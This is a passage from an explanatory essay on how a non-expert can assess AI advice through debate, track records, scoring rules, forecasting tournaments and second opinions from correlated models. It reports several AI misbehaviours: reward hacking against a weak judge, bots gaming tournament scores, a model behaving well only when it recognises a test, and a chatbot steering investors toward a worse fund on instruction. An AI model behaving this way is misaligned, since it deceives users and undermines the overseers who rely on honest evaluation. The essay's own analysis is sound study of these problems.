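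Debate may still help her indirectly if developers use it to train the AI she consults. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. But in early trials without a word limit, the judge favored longer criticisms, so the critic learned to write longer and longer ones and won almost every time.

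### A flaw that neither side can find

In the debate about primes, the opponent wins because he knows which half of the range contains the false figure. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found that the opponent may not have this advantage when people debate harder questions. In their physics debates, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest opponent knew that the conclusion was false but not which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

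Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is false, and the judge has time to check 20. An honest opponent cannot say where the error is, so the 20 steps are chosen at random and have a 2% chance of including it. Now suppose another argument of the same length is sound, but a dishonest opponent insists it contains a mistake somewhere. In both cases the judge hears a long argument and a vague complaint, and will almost certainly find 20 correct steps. If he initially thought there was a 50% chance of a flaw, these checks lower it only to 49.5%.

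No simple rule solves this problem for the judge. If he rules against opponents who cannot point to a flaw, long false arguments will win, but rejecting all long arguments would mean rejecting many sound ones.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the difficulty with a number so large that neither debater can find its prime factors. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below a certain value and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, because anyone who could reliably do so would be able to find the factors. A judge might learn to recognise this trick, because finding factors is known to be hard, but Barnes and Christiano saw no such warning sign in the physics arguments.

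They conclude that debate can justify trust in an argument only if the argument is short enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence about longer arguments. In the debates by Carro and colleagues, for instance, each side had three turns of at most 100 words.

Expert knowledge often does not fit into such an argument. A surgeon who has treated thousands of backs may be justified in being 90% sure that an operation will fail, but unable to break her reasons down into steps that a patient could check. Barnes and Christiano think this is common. So a patient who accepts only what somebody can prove step by step will turn down some good advice.

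### What the patient can do with an argument

An argument is most useful to the patient when it depends on something she can check. If the AI recommends the operation on the grounds that her pain runs down her leg, and it doesn't, she has found a mistake her surgeon might have missed. She can also ask the AI for the best case against its advice and for the facts that would decide which is right. This is more useful than asking it to defend its answer, because it can defend a wrong answer almost as well as a right one. But this method won't expose a mistake the AI makes in both arguments, such as a false belief about what the operation relieves.

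When the argument depends on facts she cannot check, she has to decide whether to trust her own verdict over the advice. In the consultancy experiments, the advisor was wrong half the time by design, so following it would have been no better than guessing. Real advisors may be right much more often. Suppose the AI gives the right advice in 90% of cases like hers, and she picks the right side of a debate 70% of the time, as the judges of the COVID-19 claims did. If a debate turns her against the AI's advice, the probability that the advice is right is still (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), or 79%, so she should follow it even though she found the other side more convincing.

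If the AI is right in only 60% of such cases, the same calculation gives 39%, and she should go with her own verdict. To know which rate applies, she needs to find out how often the AI has been right before, which she cannot learn from its arguments.

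## Track records, and how they can be faked

To learn how often an AI is right in cases like hers, the patient needs its track record, which Goldman thought might be the best of his five sources. She can sometimes check a record without being an expert, because some claims that laypeople can't assess when they are made become easy to check later. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether this was true, but on the day itself anyone in the street in Santa Fe will be able to tell. If a forecaster repeatedly gets such predictions right, a novice can infer that the forecaster has special knowledge, even if she has no idea what it consists of.

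She also has to rule out luck. Someone who guesses at ten yes-or-no questions has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. Goldman points out that experts often face questions with far more possible answers, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will help a patient. One correct choice out of 10,000 equally likely options is harder to explain by luck than ten correct yes-or-no answers.

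This reasoning works only if she picked the forecaster before seeing the results. If 10,000 people guess at ten yes-or-no questions, about ten of them will get every one right, and those ten are the most likely to advertise. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), a company founder reports that his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events, and Alexander believes him. To judge how much skill this took, a reader would also need to know how many others started with a small sum and lost it.

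### Scoring a forecast

Advisors are often unsure, so a good record takes account of how confident they were. An advisor is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The Brier score measures accuracy more directly. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and an advisor that always says 50% scores 0.25.

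Suppose two advisors predict whether each of five patients will be free of pain three months after an operation.

| Patient | Free of pain? | Advisor A | Penalty | Advisor B | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 2 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 3 | No | 30% | 0.09 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 4 | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 5 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.36 |
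| **Average** | | | **0.108** | | **0.24** |

Advisor B is perfectly calibrated, because B gave each of the five patients a 60% chance of recovery and three recovered. But no patient can learn from B's forecasts whether her chances are better or worse than the others'. B's Brier score is barely better than that of someone who always says 50%. Advisor A was badly wrong about the fourth patient but still did much better overall.

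The Brier score also rewards honesty. An advisor who believes an event is 70% likely, and reports 70%, expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 100% would raise the expected penalty to 0.30, and reporting 50% would raise it to 0.25. This incentive only works if the advisor wants a good average score. In a contest where only first place counts, a forecaster may gain by exaggerating and hoping to get lucky.

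A good score can also come from easy questions. Anyone can get a perfect Brier score by predicting every evening that the sun will rise. To compare two advisors fairly, a novice needs their forecasts on the same questions, or at least on equally hard ones.

### How many answers it takes

To tell whether an AI is right 90% of the time or only 80%, the patient needs about 80 questions whose answers somebody can check. If she asks 82 questions and requires at least 72 correct answers, an advisor who is right 80% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, and one who is right 90% of the time has about an 80% chance of passing. With fewer questions, she would have to pass more of the weaker advisors or fail more of the better ones. If she wants to compare two advisors who answered different questions, and knows neither one's accuracy, she needs nearly 160 answers from each.

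A patient who sees her doctor twice a year would take about 40 years to collect 82 answers, even if she could check them all. A chatbot can produce 82 answers in minutes, and thousands of users can pool their results. But questions whose right answers somebody knows are still scarce.

Rare but serious failures take much longer to measure. An advisor who makes a dangerous mistake in 1 case in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without one (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A tester therefore needs about 3,000 cases without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one failure turns up, she needs about 4,700 cases in total.

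### Learning whom to follow

A novice with several advisors can start using them before she knows which is best. Herrmann (2022), in *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction with expert advice*, applies a method from machine learning to Goldman's problem:

1. Every advisor starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each question, the novice averages the advisors' forecasts in proportion to their weights.
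3. She learns the outcome and gives each advisor a loss between 0 and 1, such as the Brier penalty.
4. She multiplies each advisor's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a number that sets how quickly she reacts.

Her regret is her total loss minus that of the advisor who turns out to be best. With *N* advisors, *T* questions and η set to √(8 ln *N* / *T*), her regret is at most √((*T*/2) ln *N*). For 10 advisors and 1,000 questions, this is √(500 × 2.303) ≈ 33.9, so her average loss per question is at most about 0.034 above the best advisor's. The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen to mislead her.

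In this example, η is about 0.136. Suppose that after 100 questions one advisor's total loss is 10 and another's is 24. The second advisor's weight is then e^(−0.136 × 14) times the first's, or 15% of it. If the first now says 90% and the second says 60%, and she ignores everyone else, her forecast is 86%.

Adding advisors raises the bound on her average excess loss only slightly, to 0.059 with 1,000 of them. A short record is more of a problem. With 10 advisors and 100 questions, the bound is 0.107, nearly as large as the gap between Advisors A and B. And if all ten advisors are poor, her forecasts may be no better than those of the best poor advisor.

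Herrmann wants a method that opposing political groups could accept. If each group believes that its own experts predict best, each should welcome a rule that gives more weight to the best predictors. This partly answers Levy, who argued that novices merely extend the trust they already have in certain institutions. In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* (Douven and Kriegeskorte, 2025), simulated agents also learned whom to defer to without anyone labelling the experts. The simulation used real people's probability judgements. The agents gradually gave more weight to peers who outperformed them, and they learned faster when they shared information about reputations.

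All of this depends on the novice finding out what happened. Herrmann gives the example of two mathematicians who write different answers to a hard problem. An onlooker learns nothing about who is better unless, say, a reliable computer checks the answers. The groups that fought over lockdowns still disagree about which advice worked, so they could not agree on the losses in step 3. Novices who learn only some of the outcomes can use other versions of the method, but these give weaker guarantees.

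### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

A strategic advisor chooses answers that will pass a test. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can pass a test that checks only calibration, whatever the outcomes.

Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, presents a simple version of their method. Each day, the forecaster gives the chance of rain as either 25% or 75%. To pass this lenient test in the long run, it must rain on at least half of the days with a 75% forecast and at most half of the days with a 25% forecast. The forecaster keeps track of two errors. The shortfall is how many more rainy days he needs among the 75% days, and the excess is how many rainy days too many he has among the 25% days. He then follows three rules:

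- If there is no shortfall, he forecasts 75%.
- If there is a shortfall but no excess, he forecasts 25%.
- If there are both, he chooses at random. The probability that he forecasts 25% is the shortfall divided by the sum of the two errors.

Suppose it has rained on 8 of the 20 days when a forecaster said 75%, and on 14 of the 20 days when he said 25%. Compared with rain on half the days, the 75% group has a shortfall of 2 days and the 25% group has an excess of 4. He therefore picks his next forecast at random, saying 25% with probability 2/6 and 75% with probability 4/6. If it rains, a 25% forecast adds half a day to the excess, while a 75% forecast takes half a day off the shortfall. If it stays dry, a 25% forecast takes half a day off the excess, while a 75% forecast adds half a day to the shortfall.

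These probabilities balance the possible gains and losses. The sum of the squared errors is now 2² + 4² = 20, and tomorrow it will be 20.25 on average, whether it rains or not. The sum grows by at most 0.25 per day on average, so after 10,000 days it averages at most 2,500. That corresponds to an error of about 50 days, or 0.5% of the total. The forecaster passes without having learned anything about the weather, and finer versions of the method pass stricter calibration tests.

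The forecaster has to randomise because, under any fixed rule, it could rain after every 25% forecast and be sunny after every 75% forecast. If each forecast depends on a fresh coin toss, the weather can't systematically turn out the opposite way.

### Why stricter tests can fail too

Alvaro Sandroni in 2003, and later Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni together, proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass a very wide range of tests, not just calibration. Pomatto explains in *Testable forecasts* (2021) that the result covers every test that reaches a verdict in finite time and is unlikely to fail a true expert, whatever the truth is.

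An example in *Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows why. Bob says he knows which balls are in an urn, and Alice wants to find out whether he does. Suppose there are ten colours. Alice wants a claim she can refute, so she asks Bob to name a colour she will not draw. She pays him 12 and fines him 100 if she draws that colour.

If Bob has seen the balls, he names the rarest colour, which makes up at most a tenth of them, so he expects to earn at least 12 − 10 = 2. If he has not seen them, he names a colour at random. Whatever the urn contains, Alice then has a one in ten chance of drawing that colour, so he also expects to earn 2. A fine of more than 120 would deter Bob if he had not seen the balls, but it would also deter him if he had seen equal numbers of every colour.

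Another of Pomatto's examples resembles a forecasting contest. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions, and a forecaster passes if he gave the actual set of answers a higher probability than a benchmark did. There are 1,024 possible sets of answers. An ignorant forecaster copies the benchmark, picks one set at random, declares it impossible and spreads its probability over the rest. He beats the benchmark by a tiny margin on 1,023 of the 1,024 sets, and fails only if the set he ruled out is the one that came true.

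The general proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. A forecaster who knew how nature generates the data would be likely to pass by giving the true forecast. A minimax theorem from game theory then implies that a forecaster who doesn't know this can be almost as likely to pass, however nature generates the data, by choosing a forecast at random from a suitable mixture.

A good record may still be genuine. Most forecasters have probably never tried such a strategy, and finding the right mixture may take an impractical amount of computation. Pomatto lists limits on computation as one possible way to avoid the problem, although an AI may be able to do computations that a person can't.

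### Tests that are harder to fake

Ignorant forecasters are easier to catch if a tester compares them with rivals. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a cross-calibration test, which checks outcomes separately for each combination of forecasts. Suppose one forecaster often gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise when another gives 30%. Unemployment cannot rise in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so at least one forecaster must eventually fail the test. It takes about 140 such disagreements to tell which, by the same standards as the test of 82 questions above.

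Feinberg and Stewart prove that a true expert passes the test in the long run, whatever the other forecasters do. If a true expert takes part, an ignorant forecaster fails for all but a topologically small set of possible truths, though the truth could still be likely to be in that set. If no true expert takes part, two ignorant forecasters almost never both pass a stricter version of the test, but some true experts fail it too. The test is also uninformative when forecasters agree, as AIs trained on similar data may often do.

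A tester can also demand a complete theory in advance, with a probability for every possible future, and use a test that may never reach a final verdict. In Pomatto's example, the forecaster first states the probability of every sequence of white and black swans. The tester uses this theory to choose a number *n* large enough that, if the theory is right, the chance of seeing *n* white swans in a row and a black one later is less than 5%. She rejects the theory if that happens, so a true expert has less than a 5% risk of rejection.

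Suppose an ignorant forecaster chooses at random among three theories, for which *n* is 50, 200 and 1,000. If the first 1,000 swans are white and a later one is black, the tester rejects all three theories, so choosing at random does not protect the forecaster. However, the tester can never finally accept a theory while only white swans appear, because the next one might be black.

Olszewski and Sandroni count as a theory any mechanism that takes the data so far and returns probabilities for what comes next. A saved copy of an AI model can do this if its random choices are fixed too, so an AI comes closer to providing a complete theory than a surgeon, who could not write one out for her patients' outcomes. Keeping such a copy at least prevents the supplier from changing the forecasting rule after seeing the results.

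Prior knowledge of the subject also helps the tester, because she can refuse hedged theories. Suppose she knows that a machine follows one of 100 patterns, and she requires the forecaster to name one. However an ignorant forecaster chooses, there is at least one pattern that he names no more than 1% of the time, so he cannot guarantee himself more than a 1% chance of passing.

Pomatto works out when such a test exists. He imagines an observer who assigns a probability to each theory the tester considers possible. The test can work if some assignment makes her forecasts differ sharply from those of each theory. It passes a forecaster whose theory gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the observer did. In the machine example, the observer gives each pattern a 1% chance, while an expert gives the right one 100%. To use this method, a novice needs someone else to tell her which theories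 are possible.

Unlike ignorant forecasters, true experts can often investigate further. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, use this difference to show how the kind of contract Alice offered can still work. Their example has two possible outcomes. Bob receives 250 for ruling one out, and loses 600 if it happens. If he is ignorant, the best average he can guarantee himself is 250 − 300 = −50, by tossing a coin to decide which outcome to rule out, so he declines. If he can pay 50 for a test that is right three times in four, he expects at least 250 − 150 − 50 = 50 and accepts. The terms have to be harsh enough that only someone who can investigate further would accept them.

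### AI forecasters against professionals

Forecasting tournaments compare rivals on the same questions, and AI systems did very well in them in 2026. Metaculus, a website where people predict public events, describes the Metaculus Cup as its most popular human tournament; bots may enter but cannot win prizes (Metaculus, 2026). De Neufville reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that on 20 August a bot called laertes led the summer cup with 661 points, ahead of the best human with 621, and that AI agents held five of the top ten places. He works with a company that makes such agents, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems finished first and second, the first time an AI had won the cup.

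Winning a large contest usually takes some luck as well as skill. FutureEval, another series of Metaculus tournaments, compares teams of bots and professionals more carefully. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus had chosen mainly for their track records, answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so that luck on the 99 could not get a bot onto the team. It also hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them.

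The score depends on how much probability each team gave to what happened. If an event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability). Suppose the bots say 80% and the professionals say 90%. The bots score −11.8 if the event happens and +69.3 if it does not. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for six seasons:

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
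|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means about 0.3% less. The remaining gap could easily be chance. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. If the true gap is 1.25 points, it would take more than 800 questions for the interval to exclude a tie.

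The choice of score also matters. Metaculus reports that the professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. Counting wins alone would have made the professionals look clearly better. In summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs another test called ForecastBench, reached a similar conclusion in July. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so its comparison relies on extrapolation.

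These results apply to the best systems. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the −0.26 of the top ten. A novice who reads that AI can forecast as well as professionals still has to find out whether her own AI is that good.

Metaculus also found bot makers who had raised their scores without forecasting better. Some questions, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, could only have whole-number answers but accepted decimals. Some bots put all their probability on the whole numbers, producing what Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". Human forecasters could hardly do the same because they had to enter their forecasts by clicking on a screen. The bots may still have forecast deliveries well, but their scores overstated how well. Metaculus converted such questions to a format that removes the advantage.

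### After an update

A patient rarely uses exactly the system that earned the record. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots with the same instructions but different models or search tools. The best bot, which used GPT-5.1 set to reason at length, averaged 11.3 points. The bot that used its successor, GPT-5.2, with the same setting averaged 8.6. The difference could be chance, but users cannot assume that a new version will be at least as good as the old one.

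The amount of reasoning also affected scores. GPT-5.1 averaged only 4.6 at its standard setting, and all eight models that Metaculus tested at both standard and higher settings did better at the higher one. A supplier could therefore save money by reducing the reasoning behind each answer while still advertising the model's record. This would be a form of undertreatment, and users would see the same product name as before.

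In the tournament, outside bot makers could switch to newer models during the season, so even one bot's record may combine results from several systems. Metaculus kept its own bots unchanged.

Testing a new version's forecasting takes time. Its training data may include the outcomes of the old forecasting questions, so a correct answer to one of them may reflect memory rather than foresight. The tester has to ask new questions about events that have not happened yet, then wait for the outcomes.

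### Other kinds of questions

A forecasting record is also weak evidence of how well a forecaster will do on a different kind of question. In spring 2026, the bot team beat the professionals by an average of 3.5 points on numerical questions but lost by 5.0 on multiple-choice questions. Only nine questions were multiple-choice, and Metaculus warns against reading much into the comparison. On ForecastBench, AI systems similarly first matched superforecasters on questions that a computer had generated from data series, where looking up past figures helps a great deal. Matching them on questions from prediction markets, which more often concern unusual events, took about two months longer.

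Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other types of questions, such as conditional forecasts. A conditional forecast might estimate how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

The patient's question about her back is also conditional. She wants to know her chances with the operation and without it, but she will see the result of only one choice. An AI could have an excellent record of predicting recovery after surgery and still be badly wrong about recovery without it. In the invented example from the first section, 60 in 100 patients recover with the operation and 50 in 100 without it. An AI that correctly estimated 60% with the operation but only 20% without it would make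 the operation look four times as beneficial as it is. Following up any number of surgical patients would not reveal this mistake.

Even within one field, an average can hide weak spots. Suppose an AI is right about 95% of 900 common back problems and 50% of 100 rare ones. Its overall accuracy is 90.5%, but a patient with a rare problem has only an even chance of a correct answer. She needs to know how likely the AI is to be right about her own question. In a 2026 contest described in Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, teams write programs that predict whether an AI will answer a particular question correctly, and the organisers score the predictions with the Brier score.

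### When more is at stake

An advisor may also behave well in small matters to win trust for a large one. Suppose a supplier earns 1 unit each time someone consults its AI, and expects 100 more consultations from a client who trusts it. If the supplier would lose that client by lying, the lie is profitable only if it earns more than 100 units. So even a thousand honest answers about small matters don't rule out a lie about a large one. A model that recognises tests could likewise behave well only while it is being tested, even if the supplier didn't plan this.

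Tournaments cannot rule this out, because their scoring rewards a bot for reporting its best estimate. A business can remove that reward by giving the model different instructions. The model behind the bank's chatbot nearly always named the better index fund when researchers asked it which was better, but when instructed to promote the worse fund, it led most investors to choose that one.

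## Asking a second advisor

The patient can also ask a second advisor. Goldman shows that if this advisor also recommends the operation, the agreement may add no evidence. His clearest case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is right exactly as often as the guru, but a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from a thousand followers. Likewise, a rumour becomes no more credible when four people repeat it if they all heard it from the same source.

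### When agreement adds evidence

Goldman explains this with Bayes' rule. Let H be the claim that the operation would help. When an advisor says yes, the odds of H change by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that he says yes if H is true, divided by the probability that he says yes if H is false. When a second advisor also says yes, the combined ratio is

[P(first says yes | H) / P(first says yes | not H)] × [P(second says yes | H, first says yes) / P(second says yes | not H, first says yes)]

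The first fraction is the value of the first opinion alone, and the second is what the second advisor adds. A blind follower always agrees, whether H is true or false, so the second fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. An advisor who agrees with the first only 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the first is right or wrong. A second opinion adds evidence only if the second advisor is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

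Two advisors are conditionally independent if, once you know the truth, learning one's answer doesn't help you predict the other's. They will still often agree, because both tend to be right. Goldman requires only partial independence for the second opinion to have some value, and he describes two ways it can arise. The second advisor may reach his view without the first, as when two surgeons examine the patient separately. Or he may hear the first advisor's reasons, look for objections the first missed, as a critic does in a debate, and agree only after finding that those objections fail.

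Counting the advisors on each side can mislead when some of them simply follow another's opinion. Suppose three independent surgeons, each right 80% of the time, advise against an operation, while an equally reliable professor and nine loyal former students recommend it. The three surgeons multiply the odds against the operation by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The other ten count as one opinion because the students follow the professor, so together they divide those odds by 4. A patient who started from even odds should now be 94% confident that the three surgeons are right.

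### Two advisors who are each right 80% of the time

A patient asks a yes-or-no question and initially gives each answer a 50% chance. Two advisors, each right 80% of the time whichever answer is true, tell her the same thing. Her confidence in their answer should depend on how often the second advisor is wrong when the first is wrong.

| | Second errs when first errs | Both right | Both wrong | Chance that the shared answer is right |
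|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| Some shared errors | 60% | 72% | 12% | 86% |
| One copies the other | 100% | 80% | 20% | 80% |

In the first row, the advisors agree on 68 questions out of 100 and are right on 64 of those, or 94%. In the second row, they are both wrong on 12 questions, which is 60% of the first advisor's 20 errors. They agree on 84 questions and are right on 72 of those, or 86%. The advisors in the second row agree more often than the independent ones, but the answers they agree on are less likely to be right.

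When the two advisors disagree, the patient has no reason to prefer either one, so her chance of choosing the right answer is 50% whether or not they share errors. The disagreement is still a reason to look further. Independent advisors disagree on 32 questions, and on 16 of those the first advisor is wrong and the second is right. Advisors who share errors disagree on only 16 questions, so the patient is alerted to only 8 of the first advisor's 20 mistakes.

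### Second opinions when sellers may cheat

In the markets that economists study, the prospect of a second opinion can also make the first one more honest, because a seller who expects clients to check has less reason to lie. Suppose a seller earns 1 from treating a small problem honestly and 4 from selling the same client a big treatment they don't need. If a client who checks always finds an honest seller and leaves, the first seller earns more on average by lying only when fewer than 75% of clients check.

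The client also has to pay for a second diagnosis. If it costs him 1 and an unnecessary big treatment would cost him an extra 4, he gains by checking only when more than one in four recommendations for the big treatment is false. Some dishonesty therefore survives, because if sellers never lied, no client would pay to check, and lying would become profitable again.

Asher Wolinsky showed in 1993 that clients who search among sellers can also lead them to specialise. Some sellers offer only small treatments, and clients visit them first. When such a seller says that a problem is too big for him, the client can believe it, because the seller loses the job by saying so. Clients with big problems, however, pay for two diagnoses.

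In 2003, Pesendorfer and Wolinsky studied second opinions when diagnosis takes effort the client cannot see. Clients can protect themselves by collecting opinions until two match, which rewards sellers who diagnose carefully. But if all sellers were careful, clients would accept the first opinion, and a careless seller would earn just as much for less work. Price competition makes this worse, because a lower price reduces what a seller gains from a careful diagnosis. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky found that limiting price competition can raise total welfare.

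*Second opinions in markets for expert services* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2016) found that sellers in a laboratory market overtreated clients less when clients could pay for a second diagnosis. But *On the value of second opinions* (Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2021), a field experiment on computer repairs, found that telling a repair shop what another shop had said neither raised the rate of successful repairs nor lowered the average price. One possible reason is that a shop can only guess whether a customer would take the computer elsewhere.

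A chatbot makes a second opinion almost free, so more patients can check their surgeons' advice. But agreement between advisors protects a client only if careless advisors make different mistakes. Two mechanics who guess at a fault will seldom guess the same one. If both copy their diagnosis from the same chatbot, they will agree even when it is wrong, and the client will take their agreement as confirmation.

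### The same wrong answers

Different companies' models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another dataset of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

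Models shared more of their wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A novice who picks the two best models she can find may therefore get two that make many of the same mistakes.

Kim and colleagues found that when two models both err, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This is different from the 60% in the worked example, which is how often the second advisor errs when the first does. On a yes-or-no question, two models that both err would always choose the same wrong answer, since there is only one.

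Suppose two models answer questions with four options, each is right 80% of the time, and they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both err. If they err independently, both are right on 64% of questions and share a wrong answer on 2.4%, so an answer they agree on is right 96% of the time. If the second model instead errs in 60% of the cases where the first does, both are right on 72% and share a wrong answer on 7.2%, so an answer they agree on is right 91% of the time. The patient cannot tell from Kim and colleagues' figure alone which case applies.

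*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the benchmark's questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but someone who could not answer a question herself would not have known which model to follow.

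Shared errors also matter when one AI only checks another's answer. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers and found that a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models more similar to themselves. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) cites that study's average correlation between similarity and score, 0.84 across nine judges, and argues that such overlap also makes fault harder to prove. If the patient pastes one chatbot's answer into another and asks whether it is right, the reply may mostly reflect how alike the two are.

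Gorecki and Hardt (2025) give a more moderate picture in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*. They tested 50 models on six tasks in which a model's prediction could decide someone's case. The models were similar, but it was rare for someone to be turned down by all of them with no recourse. Rewording the instructions also changed some of a single model's predictions. A patient who asks several models will therefore sometimes get a dissenting answer, though she still has to decide what to make of it.

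### Whether hard questions explain the overlap

Two students who have never met will fail many of the same exam questions, because some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that earlier studies did not allow for this. It reanalyses the datasets used by Kim and colleagues, adding a measure of each question's difficulty. With that measure included, the apparent correlations between models shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

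This does not prove that the models are independent, as Jo and colleagues point out. They had to infer a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong, so if all the models share a weakness, their method mistakes it for difficulty in the questions. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation between those models almost vanished, and it reappeared as they added models from other companies.

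Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, look for shared errors on easy questions. Two models that both fail a question nearly every other model answers correctly probably have something in common. Across 18 models from six families, they found significantly more joint failures than the questions' difficulty would predict.

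The dispute matters less to the patient than to anyone who wants to know why models err together. Suppose half of all questions are easy and two advisors always get them right, while the other half are hard and each advisor, uninfluenced by the other, gets 60% of them right. Both are then right on 68% of all questions and both wrong on 8%. If they agree, and the patient cannot tell whether her question is easy, she should be 89% confident in their answer, compared with 94% for fully independent advisors who are each also right 80% of the time overall. If she learns that the question is hard, she should be only 69% confident. Differences in difficulty alone therefore make agreement weaker evidence, especially on the hard questions, where she most needs help.

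### What a mixed panel is worth

Even if two models are not independent, a larger panel from several companies might be. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct.

A standard formula converts the average correlation *r* between the errors of *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise this above about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached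 about 94%.

All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 91% of them, which is well above the majority's usual accuracy but far below the near-certainty that nine independent votes would justify. An answer in this test counted as an error when it differed from popular opinion about what sentences mean, so the exact figures may not carry over to medicine.

The strongest models also fail together on questions with a definite answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed on the same 17, so no method of choosing among their answers could have been right on those problems. On a set of 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model got each question right when the questions were multiple choice, but every model failed on ten of them when the options were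 removed. People usually ask chatbots questions without listing the possible answers, so the result without options is closer to the patient's situation.

Chen found that combining models rarely beat the single best one, partly because weaker models outvoted a stronger one. Mixing did help when the models were about equally good. On one set of hard questions, a mixed group of three beat repeated answers from the best model by 2.7 percentage points on average.

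Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) report a similar trade-off across 15 openly available models in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' accuracy mattered as much as their diversity.

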